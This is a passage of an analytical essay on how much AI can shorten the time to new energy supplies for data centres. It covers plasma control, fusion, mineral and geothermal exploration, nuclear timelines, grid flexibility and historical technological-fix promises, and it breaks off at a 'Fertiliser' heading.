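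Jonas Degrave, Federico Felici and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to control the plasma in a tokamak in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022). In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high score. The researchers trained the network in a simulator, scoring it on how closely the plasma matched a target shape and position. They then connected it to TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, without further training. Ten thousand times a second, the network read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils.

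The network produced several plasma shapes that physicists want to study, and for 200 milliseconds it held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once. Engineers could already control most of the other shapes with conventional methods. The main advantage was that one network replaced a set of controllers that specialists had to design and tune for each new shape. TCV doesn't generate power, and its experiments last no more than about three seconds.

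In 2023 DeepMind reported up to 65 percent better accuracy in shaping the plasma in simulations, and at least three times faster training. In 2024 a Princeton-led team used reinforcement learning on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to avoid *tearing instabilities*, in which magnetic field lines break and the plasma can escape. The system could forecast an instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead, long enough to adjust the plasma and prevent it.

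In October 2025 DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which was building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts to produce more fusion energy than it takes to heat the plasma. The partners use DeepMind's fast plasma simulator, TORAX, to search for operating settings that give the most fusion power within the machine's limits. They also plan to train controllers that keep the exhaust heat from damaging the walls. SPARC's builders can try thousands of settings in software before they risk an expensive machine, which could save months of experiments.

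In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis gives three tests for whether a problem suits today's AI. The problem should have a huge number of possible combinations, a clear objective to maximise, and either enough data or a good simulator. Plasma control passes all three, but some other problems in fusion have neither enough data nor a good simulator.

Fusing deuterium and tritium releases neutrons that carry about 14 million electronvolts each, far more than most neutrons in an ordinary nuclear reactor. These neutrons knock atoms out of place in the fusion reactor's wall and create helium bubbles that make metal brittle. No existing facility produces enough neutrons of this energy to show how a wall would age over years of operation. AI can suggest alloys and improve simulations of the damage, but researchers can't confirm the results until they build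 a suitable neutron source and expose samples to it for a long time.

Fuel is a similar problem for fusion. A plant producing 1 GW of fusion power continuously would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium a year, roughly twice the world's civilian stock. It would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when a neutron hits it. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, and some neutrons will inevitably miss the lithium, so the plant also needs a material such as lead or beryllium to multiply them. AI can optimise the design, but nobody has yet run a complete tritium-producing system in a power-producing reactor. Even perfect plasma control would not remove the cost of magnets, buildings and maintenance robots. Better control would help fusion companies, but it probably won't determine when they can sell electricity.

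### Copper and underground heat

AI is better suited to mineral exploration. Companies find nothing worth mining in most of the holes they drill, and a hole can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Decades of geological maps, soil samples and magnetic surveys contain useful clues, but no single geologist could read them all. KoBold Metals, a Californian company, combines these records in models that estimate what lies underground and how uncertain each estimate is. It then drills where a result would reduce that uncertainty the most.

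KoBold's best-known success is Mingomba in Zambia, which it announced in 2024 as an exceptionally large and rich copper deposit after more than a year of drilling. Earlier owners had already found the deposit and estimated it at 247 million tonnes of ore with 3.64 percent copper. That comes to 9 million tonnes of metal, or about five months of the world's mine production. KoBold worked out where the richest ore lies, which strongly affects whether a mine is worth building. The mine is planned for the 2030s.

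Geothermal plants make electricity from hot underground water. Reservoirs with hot springs above them are easy to find, but many have no signs at the surface, and companies used to find these mostly by accident. Zanskar, a start-up in Utah, trained models on known reservoirs and applied them to geological data from across the American West. In 2025 it drilled at a site in western Nevada with no surface signs and no history of exploration, and found a permeable reservoir at about 120°C some 800 metres down. The company calls it the first commercially promising hidden system the industry has found in over thirty years.

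This is a stronger claim to discovery than Mingomba, and geothermal plants supply power day and night, which data centres need. But a conventional geothermal plant in Nevada typically supplies tens of megawatts, a small fraction of what the largest AI data centre needs. Zanskar would have to repeat its success many times to meet a meaningful share of AI's total demand. Companies also publicise their successes more than their dry holes, so it is hard to tell how much better the models are than good geologists with the same data.

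### Whether materials will follow mathematics

AI's results in mathematics are the best reason to expect it to contribute much more to energy technologies and materials than it has so far. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, some with proofs that a computer can check line by line. 机器之心 reports that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT's most intensive thinking mode. A month earlier, OpenAI announced that over ten thousand agents had worked for about 88 hours on a proof related to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Two or three years before, language models had struggled with school mathematics competitions. Extrapolating from GNoME or the A-Lab of 2023 could underestimate AI's future contribution to materials discovery, as judging it by those competitions would have underestimated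 its progress in mathematics.

Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, which builds AI for scientific research, told Scientific American that discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize are "intelligence-limited" rather than limited by the number of experiments. If he is right, a much better reasoner could do more with the experiments we already have.

Fedus explains why AI made progress in mathematics first. Software can check a mathematical proof at almost no cost, so a model can make millions of attempts and learn from each one. But the only way to find out whether an alloy cracks at high temperature is to heat it. Published experiments are a poor substitute for new ones, because papers leave out important details and rarely report failures. Two groups that do the same experiment can also get different results. Fedus says building laboratories is unavoidable, and Periodic has spent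 its money on them.

The slow stages of development limit how much time AI can save. Suppose a new battery material takes ten years to reach the market, with one year to choose it, two to make and measure it, and seven to test how it ages and build a production line. If AI makes the choice instantly and the laboratory work ten times faster, the total falls only to 7.2 years. Beam's side can reasonably reply that most candidates fail at some stage, and a company may then have to start again. If better choices raised the success rate from one candidate in ten to one in two, a company would need two attempts on average instead of ten. AI could therefore save far more time by avoiding failures than by speeding up each attempt.

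AI seems able to avoid some of them, as the model that predicts disorder shows. But a model can learn which batteries fail after eight years only if someone has kept batteries that long and recorded what happened. So the mathematical results seem to be a good guide to how well AI will choose crystals and interpret measurements, but a poor guide to how soon power companies will have better equipment.

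Researchers could test this by publishing their predictions before they make anything and reporting every failure. The Florida result, three new compounds from 34 attempts, gives them a baseline. If a 2027 model chose 34 targets from many chemical families and 25 of them formed as predicted, that would strongly support Beam. If success rates rose like that but the wait for a tested device stayed the same, slow experiments would be the limit. A company could also give an AI system to a random half of its research teams and compare how many products each half develops. That would provide the evidence that the MIT paper only appeared to provide. A simpler test for exploration would be to have geologists and a model each choose twenty places to drill from the same data.

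## How long new power supplies and mines take to build

A new way of generating electricity goes through several stages before it can power a data centre. Researchers work out a design, and engineers build a demonstration plant to test it. Regulators license the design, crews build a commercial plant, and companies build more plants until together they supply gigawatts. As with new battery materials, the later stages limit how much time AI can save by speeding up research. Those later stages account for most or all of the wait for several of the supplies that AI companies are counting on.

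### A reactor with the research time removed

TerraPower is building a nuclear reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. Bill Gates founded the company in 2006, according to Camacho's *TerraPower’s Wyoming project secures NRC construction permit* (2026). Its Natrium design cools the reactor with liquid sodium and stores heat in molten salt, which lets a plant rated at 345 MW temporarily supply 500 MW. Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026) reports that the permit followed five years of engineering and a million hours of staff time.

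TerraPower applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in March 2024 for a permit to build its Kemmerer plant, which it expects to complete in 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*. The NRC issued the permit in March 2026, and construction officially began in April. Kemmerer is both the demonstration and the first commercial Natrium plant. TerraPower has an agreement with Meta for up to eight more plants by 2035, the trade publication ENR reports. The first of these could arrive as early as 2032, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

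| Stage | Years, as planned | If research took no time | If licensing also took half as long and building a third less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, 2006–2020 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Engineering before the application, 2021–early 2024 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Licensing, 2024–2026 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Construction, 2026–2030 | 5 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Repetition, 2031–2035 | 5 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Total | 30 | 15 | about 11 |

Cutting research time to zero would halve the total, but the remaining fifteen years would still match the longest timeline Hassabis has given for AI to help solve the energy crisis. Even in the fastest case, electricity use by AI-focused data centres would grow more than tenfold over the period, at the 25 percent annual growth the IEA projects. The eight plants would supply about 2.8 GW, enough to power about six weeks' worth of new AI servers if memory production allows 25 GW of them a year.

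The research row probably overstates how much time AI could have saved. TerraPower spent much of that time on an earlier design, and in 2018 it lost its Chinese partner when the US government restricted nuclear exports. Completion in 2030 is also three years later than the Department of Energy's original target, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*. Much of that delay came from trouble getting the fuel, which a better reactor design would not have supplied. The reactor needs a more enriched form of uranium that only Russia sold commercially when it invaded Ukraine.

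AI might also help engineers design a plant that is easier to build, which would shorten the later stages. The last column allows for some of that, but it also assumes TerraPower will meet its future dates. Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, has said that nuclear plants in most countries finish eight years late on average, according to Power Technology. A delay of that length would add about twice as much time as faster licensing and construction save in the table.

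China's Linglong One, a 125 MW reactor on the island of Hainan, had a shorter timeline with even less research. World Nuclear News' *Control room commissioned at Chinese SMR* dates the start of development to 2010, the preliminary design to 2014 and an international safety review to 2016. Builders poured the first concrete in July 2021 and planned to finish 58 months later, in May 2026. If the preliminary design had taken no time, the project would still have needed about twelve of the sixteen years from 2010 to 2026. The five years between the safety review and the first concrete were longer than either the design work or the planned construction.

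### Reactors on paper and reactors in operation

Linglong One is a *small modular reactor* (SMR), a type whose parts can be made in series in a factory to reduce work on site. The IEA reports that data centre operators' conditional agreements to buy power from SMRs rose from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW by 2026. Because the agreements are conditional, the total reflects buyers' interest rather than financed capacity.

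In *Multiple signs point towards a new era for nuclear power*, the IEA expects the first commercial SMR projects to start operating around 2030. Under the policies in force at the time, it projected 40 GW of SMRs worldwide by 2050, which is less than data centre operators alone have now conditionally agreed to buy. The agency thought 120 GW was possible with more government support and simpler rules.

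The most advanced Western small modular reactor project is at Darlington in Ontario. The owner received its construction licence in April 2025, made its final investment decision a month later and had the foundation in place about a year after that. It expects the first 300 MW unit by the end of 2030. According to Canary Media's *Small modular reactors are gaining steam globally. Will any get built?*, all four units could cost around $15 billion. That is $12,500 per kilowatt, more than a quarter of the cost per kilowatt of a leading AI data centre. AI companies could afford it, but paying more now would not bring the first unit forward by much.

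Few countries are building the same reactor design repeatedly and quickly. Construction began on eleven reactors in 2025, nine in China and two in Russia, while three reactors joined the grid and seven closed permanently, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026). Tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050 would eventually require building reactors at about six times the current rate.

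Restarting a closed reactor avoids most of these stages. Palisades, an 805 MW plant in Michigan that shut in May 2022, is due to be the first in the United States to return from decommissioning. Its owner, Holtec, once aimed to restart it by the end of 2025. In late October 2026 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, said it might restart by the end of November, as Carmody and Smith reported in *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026). On 30 November the reactor was fuelled but still cold, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). Holtec still has to finish some work, test the safety systems, heat the reactor and start the nuclear reaction.

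One of the plant's delays this autumn began when a fuel assembly tilted after the loading machine released it, and Holtec stopped loading. The delay had nothing to do with design or regulation. Engineers took only two weeks to design, build and deliver a special machine to retrieve the assembly, and AI could perhaps help solve such problems even faster.

Constellation is restarting the 835 MW Crane plant in Pennsylvania, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, under a 20-year contract with Microsoft. It has moved the planned restart from 2028 to 2027, as World Nuclear News reported in *Crane Clean Energy Centre on track for ahead-of-schedule restart*. NextEra plans to restart the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa in 2029. All three restarts together would supply about 2.3 GW. There are few other candidates, because most closed American reactors are too far into demolition.

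### Fusion's moving dates

Commonwealth Fusion Systems began SPARC, its demonstration tokamak, in 2021. It was 60 percent complete in July 2025, according to *Our Fusion Future*, a presentation by the company's chief executive, Mumgaard (2025). Kaufman reported in *‘It’ll take more’* that a year later it was about 80 percent complete and the company expected to finish assembling it in early to mid-2027. At 20 percentage points a year, it would be complete in the summer of 2027, but the last 20 percent could take longer because crews only then find out whether the parts work together.

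The company originally planned to run SPARC in 2025, according to the website Mentat. In January 2026 the company said the machine would be nearly complete by the end of the year and produce its first plasma in 2027, Fortune (2026) reported. By August it had tested 13 of the 18 large magnets that hold the plasma in place, and they performed almost identically, according to the company's own article, Shankland's *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026). Outside physicists had doubted the magnets more than any other part.

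SPARC's first plasma will be at low power, and operators will then raise the power in steps until fusion releases more energy than it takes to heat the plasma. No tokamak has done this, although governments have built more than 150 since the 1960s. Even if SPARC does, it will not supply electricity, and a power plant has to generate enough to run its own magnets, pumps and heating systems.

ARC, a planned plant of about 400 MW in Virginia, is meant to do that. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) says it should deliver power in the early 2030s, while Kaufman says the company is aiming for 2030. SPARC will have taken about six years to build. If ARC takes as long and work starts in earnest once SPARC runs, it will be ready around 2033, so 2030 looks very optimistic. The company applied for ARC's grid connection in April 2026, years before it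 could use one, so that the wait for the connection overlaps with the wait for the plant.

Helion, the fusion company in which Altman has invested, has the earliest target date but has become vaguer about it. In 2025 it still said it would begin supplying electricity to Microsoft in 2028 from Orion, its plant in Washington State. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that Helion now promises only "initial operations" that year on its website, without defining the term. A Helion director told a conference in the summer that the plant would certainly not reach its full 50 MW in 2028. Full power will come in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. Microsoft's contract requires a grid connection and the start of operations by the end of 2028, but it is unclear whether Helion must deliver any power by then.

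Helion has also changed the goal for its prototype, Polaris, from "net electricity", which it once expected as early as 2024, to "demonstrating electricity from fusion". A machine can do that while using far more electricity than it makes. Two plasma physicists published papers in 2026 questioning whether Helion's approach can work. One of them, Timothée Nicolas, told Neuhauser that some of Helion's assumptions seem wrong by orders of magnitude. Helion replies that it can recover energy more efficiently than the physicists assume, and before its fuel cools.

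Licensing has not held back Helion's Orion fusion plant. In June 2026, the company received both state licences it needs for the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone* (2026), before it had shown that its prototype could produce net electricity. The main obstacle to fusion is still getting the machines to work, so AI could help more with fusion than with ordinary reactors.

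| Project | Earlier date | Date as of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC, first plasma | 2025 | 2027 |
| Helion's Orion | electricity in 2028 | "initial operations" in 2028, full power in 2029 or later |
| Natrium at Kemmerer, completion | 2027 | 2030 |
| Palisades, restart | end of 2025 | still preparing on 30 November 2026 |
| Crane, restart | 2028 | 2027 |

Only Crane's date has moved forward. It is an old plant with a proven design, and none of the five is producing power yet.

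### Supplies that need no new science

Gas generators on a data centre's own site can start running within months if the developer already has the machines. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Satellite images show that developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the American projects the agency tracks.

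The IEA calculates that a data centre without a grid connection also needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its load. Some generators have to stand by in case others fail, and the load of an AI data centre can swing by more than half its rated power within a second. If the 15 to 27 GW refers to generators, they could reliably serve only 9 to 21 GW of demand, or 8 to 19 percent of the 112 GW the IEA expects data centres to add between 2025 and 2030. The extra generators also lengthen the queue for turbines.

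Solar panels with batteries avoid that queue. In January 2025 the Emirati company Masdar and Abu Dhabi's state utility announced a project to supply 1 GW around the clock from 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries, for about $6 billion. The batteries can supply the full 1 GW for 19 hours, enough to last through the night. Masdar plans to have the project operating in 2027, less than three years after the announcement. The Darlington reactors cost about twice as much per GW, and the first isn't due until the end of 2030.

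Solar panels with batteries suit a desert site better than most places where companies want data centres. In Virginia the panels would produce far less in winter, and batteries that last a night cannot store summer power for January, so developers there would need gas or the grid as a backup. The panels also take up a lot of land, and neighbours may object. Still, a company that can choose where to build could get a steady gigawatt this way by 2029 without waiting for any discovery.

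*Enhanced geothermal* falls between the established and the experimental supplies. Engineers drill into hot, dry rock, crack it with high-pressure water, and pump water through the cracks to collect the heat, so they don't need a natural reservoir like the one Zanskar found in Nevada. Fervo Energy's pilot in Nevada has supplied about 3.5 MW since 2023. That year, Fervo also broke ground on its first large plant, Cape Station in Utah, which has contracts for far more power. The company scheduled the plant's first 100 MW for 2026 and another 400 MW by 2028.

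Fervo has also become faster with practice. It drilled one of its early wells at Cape Station in 21 days, about 70 percent less time than its first horizontal well in Nevada took. Most of the tools came from the oil and gas industry. AI can help choose where to drill and interpret the sensor data, but crews still have to drill dozens of wells, and only operating experience will show how quickly the rock cools.

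### Data centres in orbit

Some companies propose to avoid power grids and planning approval on Earth by putting data centres in orbit. A satellite in the right orbit has almost constant sunlight, so it needs no power station and few batteries. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites as data centres. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites with the imaging company Planet by early 2027.

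Only much smaller systems have flown so far. In November 2025, the start-up Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with one Nvidia H100, a chip that draws about 700 watts, and ran a small language model on it. This showed that a modern AI chip can work in orbit, at roughly a millionth of the scale of the largest data centres on the ground.

Elon Musk has suggested that future satellites could provide 100 kilowatts of computing power per tonne. A gigawatt of these satellites would then weigh 10,000 tonnes and need 100 launches of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes. Google's researchers think launch prices, which are many times higher today, would have to fall to around $200 per kilogram, and they consider this possible by the mid-2030s. At that price, launching a gigawatt would cost $2 billion, or 4 to 5 percent of the cost of a data centre on the ground.

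Cooling a data centre is harder in orbit than on the ground, because in a vacuum heat can leave only as radiation. A surface at 60°C radiates about 700 watts per square metre, so shedding a gigawatt would take at least 0.7 square kilometres of panels radiating from both sides. Orbital data centres also need the same scarce memory as those on Earth, and nobody can send a technician to replace a failed chip. They are possible, but unlikely to relieve any shortage this decade.

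### From an ore deposit to a mine

Mines take even longer than reactors. S&P Global found that mines that opened between 2020 and 2024 had taken almost 18 years from discovery to production, compared with about six years for those that opened in the 1990s. In the United States the average is about 29 years. Geologists drill for years to measure a deposit, engineers study whether mining it would be profitable, and the company then needs permits, money, roads, power and water. Construction usually takes only a few years.

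Those figures start at discovery, so finding deposits faster doesn't reduce them. KoBold's software can shorten the next step, measuring the deposit, but the company still doesn't plan to open the Mingomba mine until the 2030s.

The Resolution deposit in Arizona, one of the largest untapped copper deposits in the world, was discovered in 1995 and still hasn't been mined. Rio Tinto and BHP know where the copper is and have the money to extract it. But the mine would eventually collapse a site that the San Carlos Apache consider sacred, and opponents have fought the necessary land exchange in Congress and the courts. Better geological knowledge can't settle that dispute. For the next ten years, extra demand for copper will have to be met mostly by expanding existing mines, recycling, and substituting aluminium where it is suitable.

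### Using capacity that already exists

The quickest relief comes from power plants and lines that sit partly idle. Grids have to be large enough for the few hours of highest demand, so a data centre that uses less power in those hours can connect without new power plants. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimate that American grids have 76 GW of spare capacity for users that cut their yearly energy use by 0.25 percent, which is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year.

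In May 2025 the start-up Emerald AI worked with Nvidia, Oracle and the local utility in Phoenix, Arizona, to test software that cuts a computing cluster's power use when demand on the grid peaks. The software controlled 256 GPUs. During the peak, it slowed or paused jobs whose users had agreed to wait and left urgent ones alone. The cluster used 25 percent less power for three hours and kept the promised level of service.

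Losing 0.25 percent of the year would cost a 1 GW site about $22 million, at $9,000 a year per kilowatt for the chips and buildings. Huang's figure for the revenue lost by opening a quarter late is $10 billion. Operators should therefore readily accept such a deal if it gets them connected sooner.

But the trial was small, and an operator whose customers all want immediate answers has fewer jobs to pause. Batteries or backup generators could power the jobs it can't pause, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of battery storage by 2030, mainly to smooth swings in their own power use. The Duke estimate also doesn't account for whether transmission lines can carry the spare power to each site. Grid operators and their regulators mostly decide whether to offer such connections. A 2025 Texas law requires large new users to be able to cut their demand in an emergency.

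Software can also let existing transmission lines carry more power. Temperature often limits how much current a line can carry, because hot wires expand and sag towards the ground. Operators have traditionally set this limit by assuming a hot day with little wind. *Dynamic line rating* uses sensors and weather forecasts to calculate the actual limit each hour. The heat in a wire rises with the square of the current, so if the wind carries away 50 percent more heat, the line can safely carry √1.5 ≈ 1.22 times as much current.

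In the early 2010s, the Texas utility Oncor tested dynamic line rating, which adjusts a power line's limit to current conditions. It gained 6 to 14 percent in capacity over ratings that already accounted for air temperature. The gain over a fixed rating was much larger, but a utility can get part of it by adjusting for air temperature alone. The extra capacity is smallest on hot, still afternoons, when air conditioning pushes up demand. On some routes, a transformer or voltage stability sets the limit, so cooler wires don't add capacity.

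Faster software could shorten the studies that precede a grid connection. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the American Midwest, tried a program from the start-up Pearl Street that reproduced in ten days a study that had originally taken almost two years. The comparison overstates the time saved by the software, because much of the original time was spent collecting data and correcting applications. The program also relies more on fast numerical methods than on AI. But engineers may have to repeat a study for everyone further back in the queue each time a developer drops out, and a fast tool saves time on each repeat.

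After a grid study is finished, the upgrades it calls for still have to be built. PJM, the grid operator for Crane, agreed that the plant could reconnect from 2027 but found that the upgrades needed to deliver all its power safely might take until after 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*.

Language models can also help with licence applications by drafting documents and checking them against thousands of pages of rules. In 2025, Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory began working on software to draft such applications. TerraPower's million staff hours are about 500 years of work for one person. Much of that time went into designing and analysing the reactor, which AI can also help with.

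Simpler procedures have already shortened regulatory review. The NRC had allowed 27 months to review TerraPower's Kemmerer plant and finished in 18, after a streamlined hearing, and the safety review cost 11 percent less than budgeted, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor*. TerraPower still needs a separate operating licence, and the NRC will want to see how the finished plant performs in tests, which a well-written application can't replace.

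### What would shorten each delay

AI helps most when people are waiting for an answer, such as the result of a grid connection study, the shape of an ore body or the behaviour of a fusion plasma. It can shorten some of these waits from years to weeks, and probably will. It helps less when only a long experiment can provide the answer.

Money can speed up construction where suppliers could expand but don't trust demand to last. A data centre company that pays in advance for turbines or transformers takes on the risk that demand will fall, and one that pays for a second and third reactor lets the builder keep a trained crew together. Extra spending adds solar with batteries faster than any other supply. The AI industry has plenty of money, and the largest technology companies spent over $400 billion in 2025.

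Political decisions can save the most time per hour of work. Constellation asked federal regulators on 31 March 2026 to let Crane take over the grid rights of one of its gas and oil plants. They agreed two months later, on 1 June, according to Nuclear News's *FERC approves Constellation waiver request on Crane restart* (2026). The approval makes it more likely that Crane can deliver its full power years before the grid upgrades are ready. But the older plant gives up its rights, so the grid gains less than Crane's full 835 MW. Regulators can use AI to predict what a decision would do, which may make deciding easier, but AI can't make a county or a tribe want the project.

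Companies can also save time by starting one stage before finishing the previous one. TerraPower began building the non-nuclear parts of its Kemmerer plant in June 2024, almost two years before it had a permit to build the reactor. If the NRC had refused the permit, most of that work would have been wasted. If AI could better predict whether a design will work and pass review, starting early would be less risky and more companies would do it. AI could therefore save time even for technologies whose research is already complete.

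## How earlier promises of technological relief turned out

Engineers and officials have often promised that a new technology would end a shortage, and several of those promises closely resemble the ones now made for AI. Some of the technologies missed their promised dates by decades, while others improved faster than nearly all official forecasters thought possible.

### Weinberg's technological fix

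Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term *technological fix* in 1965, according to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018). *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966) describes it as a technical remedy that removes a social problem, or makes it easier to solve, without requiring people to change their attitudes. Schmidt proposes such a fix when he favors betting on AI over constraining it.

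Weinberg used water as one example. Officials in Southern California could try to persuade people to use less, or they could desalinate seawater with cheap nuclear power so that residents could keep watering their lawns. He had "little doubt" that huge nuclear desalting plants would appear on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years. Large desalination plants have since been built, but hardly any run on nuclear power, and most new ones push seawater through mass-produced membranes.

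Weinberg conceded that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another. He thought their greatest benefit might be to buy time.

Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises three conditions that Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson set out in 2008 for a technological fix to work. Most of the solution must come from the technology itself. People must be able to tell whether it works by measures that few dispute. And research should improve an existing standard technique. Vaccines meet all three conditions, so they prevent disease even in a badly run health system. No method of teaching children to read has done as well, because the results depend on teachers, schools and incentives, and experts still disagree about which method is best.

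### "Too cheap to meter"

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter". Some defenders of nuclear power say he meant fusion. In *Too Cheap to Meter*, Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, finds no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. Days after the speech, reporters asked Strauss about ordinary nuclear reactors, and he repeated the prediction and said he hoped to live to see it come true. Electricity in American homes was still metered when he died in 1974, and it is still metered today.

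Strauss was speaking for himself, and the power industry doubted him from the start. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called the idea "a myth" because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were free, customers would have had to pay for the plant and the wires.

Construction costs for the plants then rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France between the 1960s and the 2000s, according to Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*. Engineers had expected costs to fall. They usually assume that a technology has a *learning rate*, a fixed percentage by which its cost falls each time the total amount built doubles. Guidelines for new reactors assume about 6 percent. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, estimated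 the actual rate for 107 American plants at minus 115 percent, so each doubling multiplied the cost by 2.15. In three of the four standard designs they examined, the first plant was cheaper than any later plant that repeated the design.

For one common reactor design, 72 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering services, scheduling and on-site supervision. Builders kept changing plans to satisfy new safety rules, sometimes after crews had started work. AI could plausibly help with the office work involved, but much of the trouble came from how regulators, owners and builders dealt with one another, which better software would not necessarily have changed.

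Nuclear construction costs don't have to rise. China had halved its costs by the early 2000s and has kept them roughly stable since. Liu and colleagues attribute this to domestic suppliers, steady regulation and cheap state finance. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, also found that cost trends varied widely across 349 reactors in seven countries. Strauss's prediction therefore failed at least as much because of how countries organised construction as because of the technology.

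### Seventy years of fusion dates

At a United Nations conference in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would have useful electricity from fusion by 1975, according to TIME's *The Atomic Future*. In 1968, the physicist David Rose thought full-scale development could begin within five years and fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that, according to Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*. In its *Fusion Power Program Plan* (1976), ERDA, the US government's energy research agency, expected a demonstration reactor between 1993 and 2005. Congress made a demonstration plant at the turn of the century a national goal in *Public Law 96-386* (1980). By 1995, the government was aiming for a demonstration reactor by about 2025 and commercial plants by about 2040, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

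Supporters of fusion blame a lack of money, and they have a good case. The 1976 dates depended on funding of about $15 billion in 1978 dollars. Dean (2004) recounts in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* that the government never carried out the 1980 law and that budgets fell over the next two decades. In 1990 an advisory panel wanted annual funding to reach $620 million by 1996, but Congress provided $244 million. Dean worked for an association that promotes fusion, but the plan lost most of its budget, so it wasn't a fair test of the physics.

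Money doesn't explain every delay, though. The government paid for the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser in California that Dean said was meant to ignite a pellet of fusion fuel around 2010. It first succeeded in December 2022. Private companies have missed dates too. Manheimer, a critic of fusion start-ups, lists several of their forecasts in *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (2024). Helion expected to reach scientific break-even by 2017, and General Fusion planned a working reactor by 2020. Most companies in a survey cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* now expect a commercially viable plant by 2035.

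Some evidence suggests that the predicted date for a demonstration fusion plant has stopped receding. *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) collected 45 statements published between 1986 and 2022. A curve fitted to them puts the expected wait at 27.8 years a decade before the study and 17.8 years at the time of the study, so both point to about 2041. A straight line fits less well, and its trend isn't statistically significant. On that line, the wait shrinks by only 2.5 years each decade, so the date still recedes by 7.5 years. A steady date would be real progress, but the data are poor because many of the 45 statements are versions of the old joke that fusion is always thirty or fifty years away.

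### The superconductors of 1986

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, discovered a ceramic that superconducts at about 30 kelvin, well above the previous record. Within a year, physicists in Alabama and Houston had reached 93 kelvin. Nitrogen boils at 77 kelvin, so cheap liquid nitrogen could replace scarce liquid helium as the coolant. Newspapers and politicians looked forward to power lines without losses and levitating trains, but mostly gave no firm dates.

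The new materials were brittle, and current passed poorly between crystal grains that pointed in different directions. Manufacturers had to learn to coat hundreds of metres of metal tape with a thin film whose grains were almost all aligned. A 600-metre superconducting cable joined Long Island's transmission grid in 2008, which was 22 years after the discovery, and such cables are still rare.

Superconducting cables are rare partly because ordinary cables work well. American power lines lose only about 5 percent of the electricity they carry, so even a perfect superconducting grid could save no more than that. (Hassabis's 30 to 40 percent for grid efficiency can't refer to losses in the wires.) Superconducting tape has turned out to be more useful in very strong magnets. The magnets in Commonwealth Fusion Systems' SPARC use it, and without it the machine would have to be much larger. The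 discovery did help energy research, but about 35 years later and not in the application most people had expected.

### What computing was supposed to save

The closest precedent for the claim that AI will save more energy than it uses comes from the computing industry. In 2008 the Climate Group and the Global e-Sustainability Initiative (GeSI), a group of technology and telecommunications companies, published *SMART 2020*. It forecast that computing could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 7.8 billion tonnes a year by 2020, five times the industry's own footprint. GeSI's 2015 report, *SMARTer2030*, raised the figure to 12 billion tonnes by 2030, nearly ten times the footprint.

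*SMART 2020* projected that the world would emit about 52 billion tonnes in 2020 without the savings from computing. The UN Environment Programme estimates that the world emitted about that much in 2019, the last year before the pandemic, even excluding deforestation and other changes in land use. These figures show no clear sign of a 15 percent cut. Emissions might still have been higher without computing, but nobody can observe what they would have been.

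Later researchers criticised the method. In 2016, Jens Malmodin and Vlad Coroama examined the forecasts for smart electricity meters and questioned applying results from small trials to whole populations. Households that volunteer for a trial may be unusually keen to save. In 2021, Charlotte Freitag and colleagues objected that such forecasts neglect rebound and that the industry's earlier efficiency gains had coincided with rising emissions. The IEA's estimate of AI's potential savings also extrapolates from case studies.

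### Fertiliser

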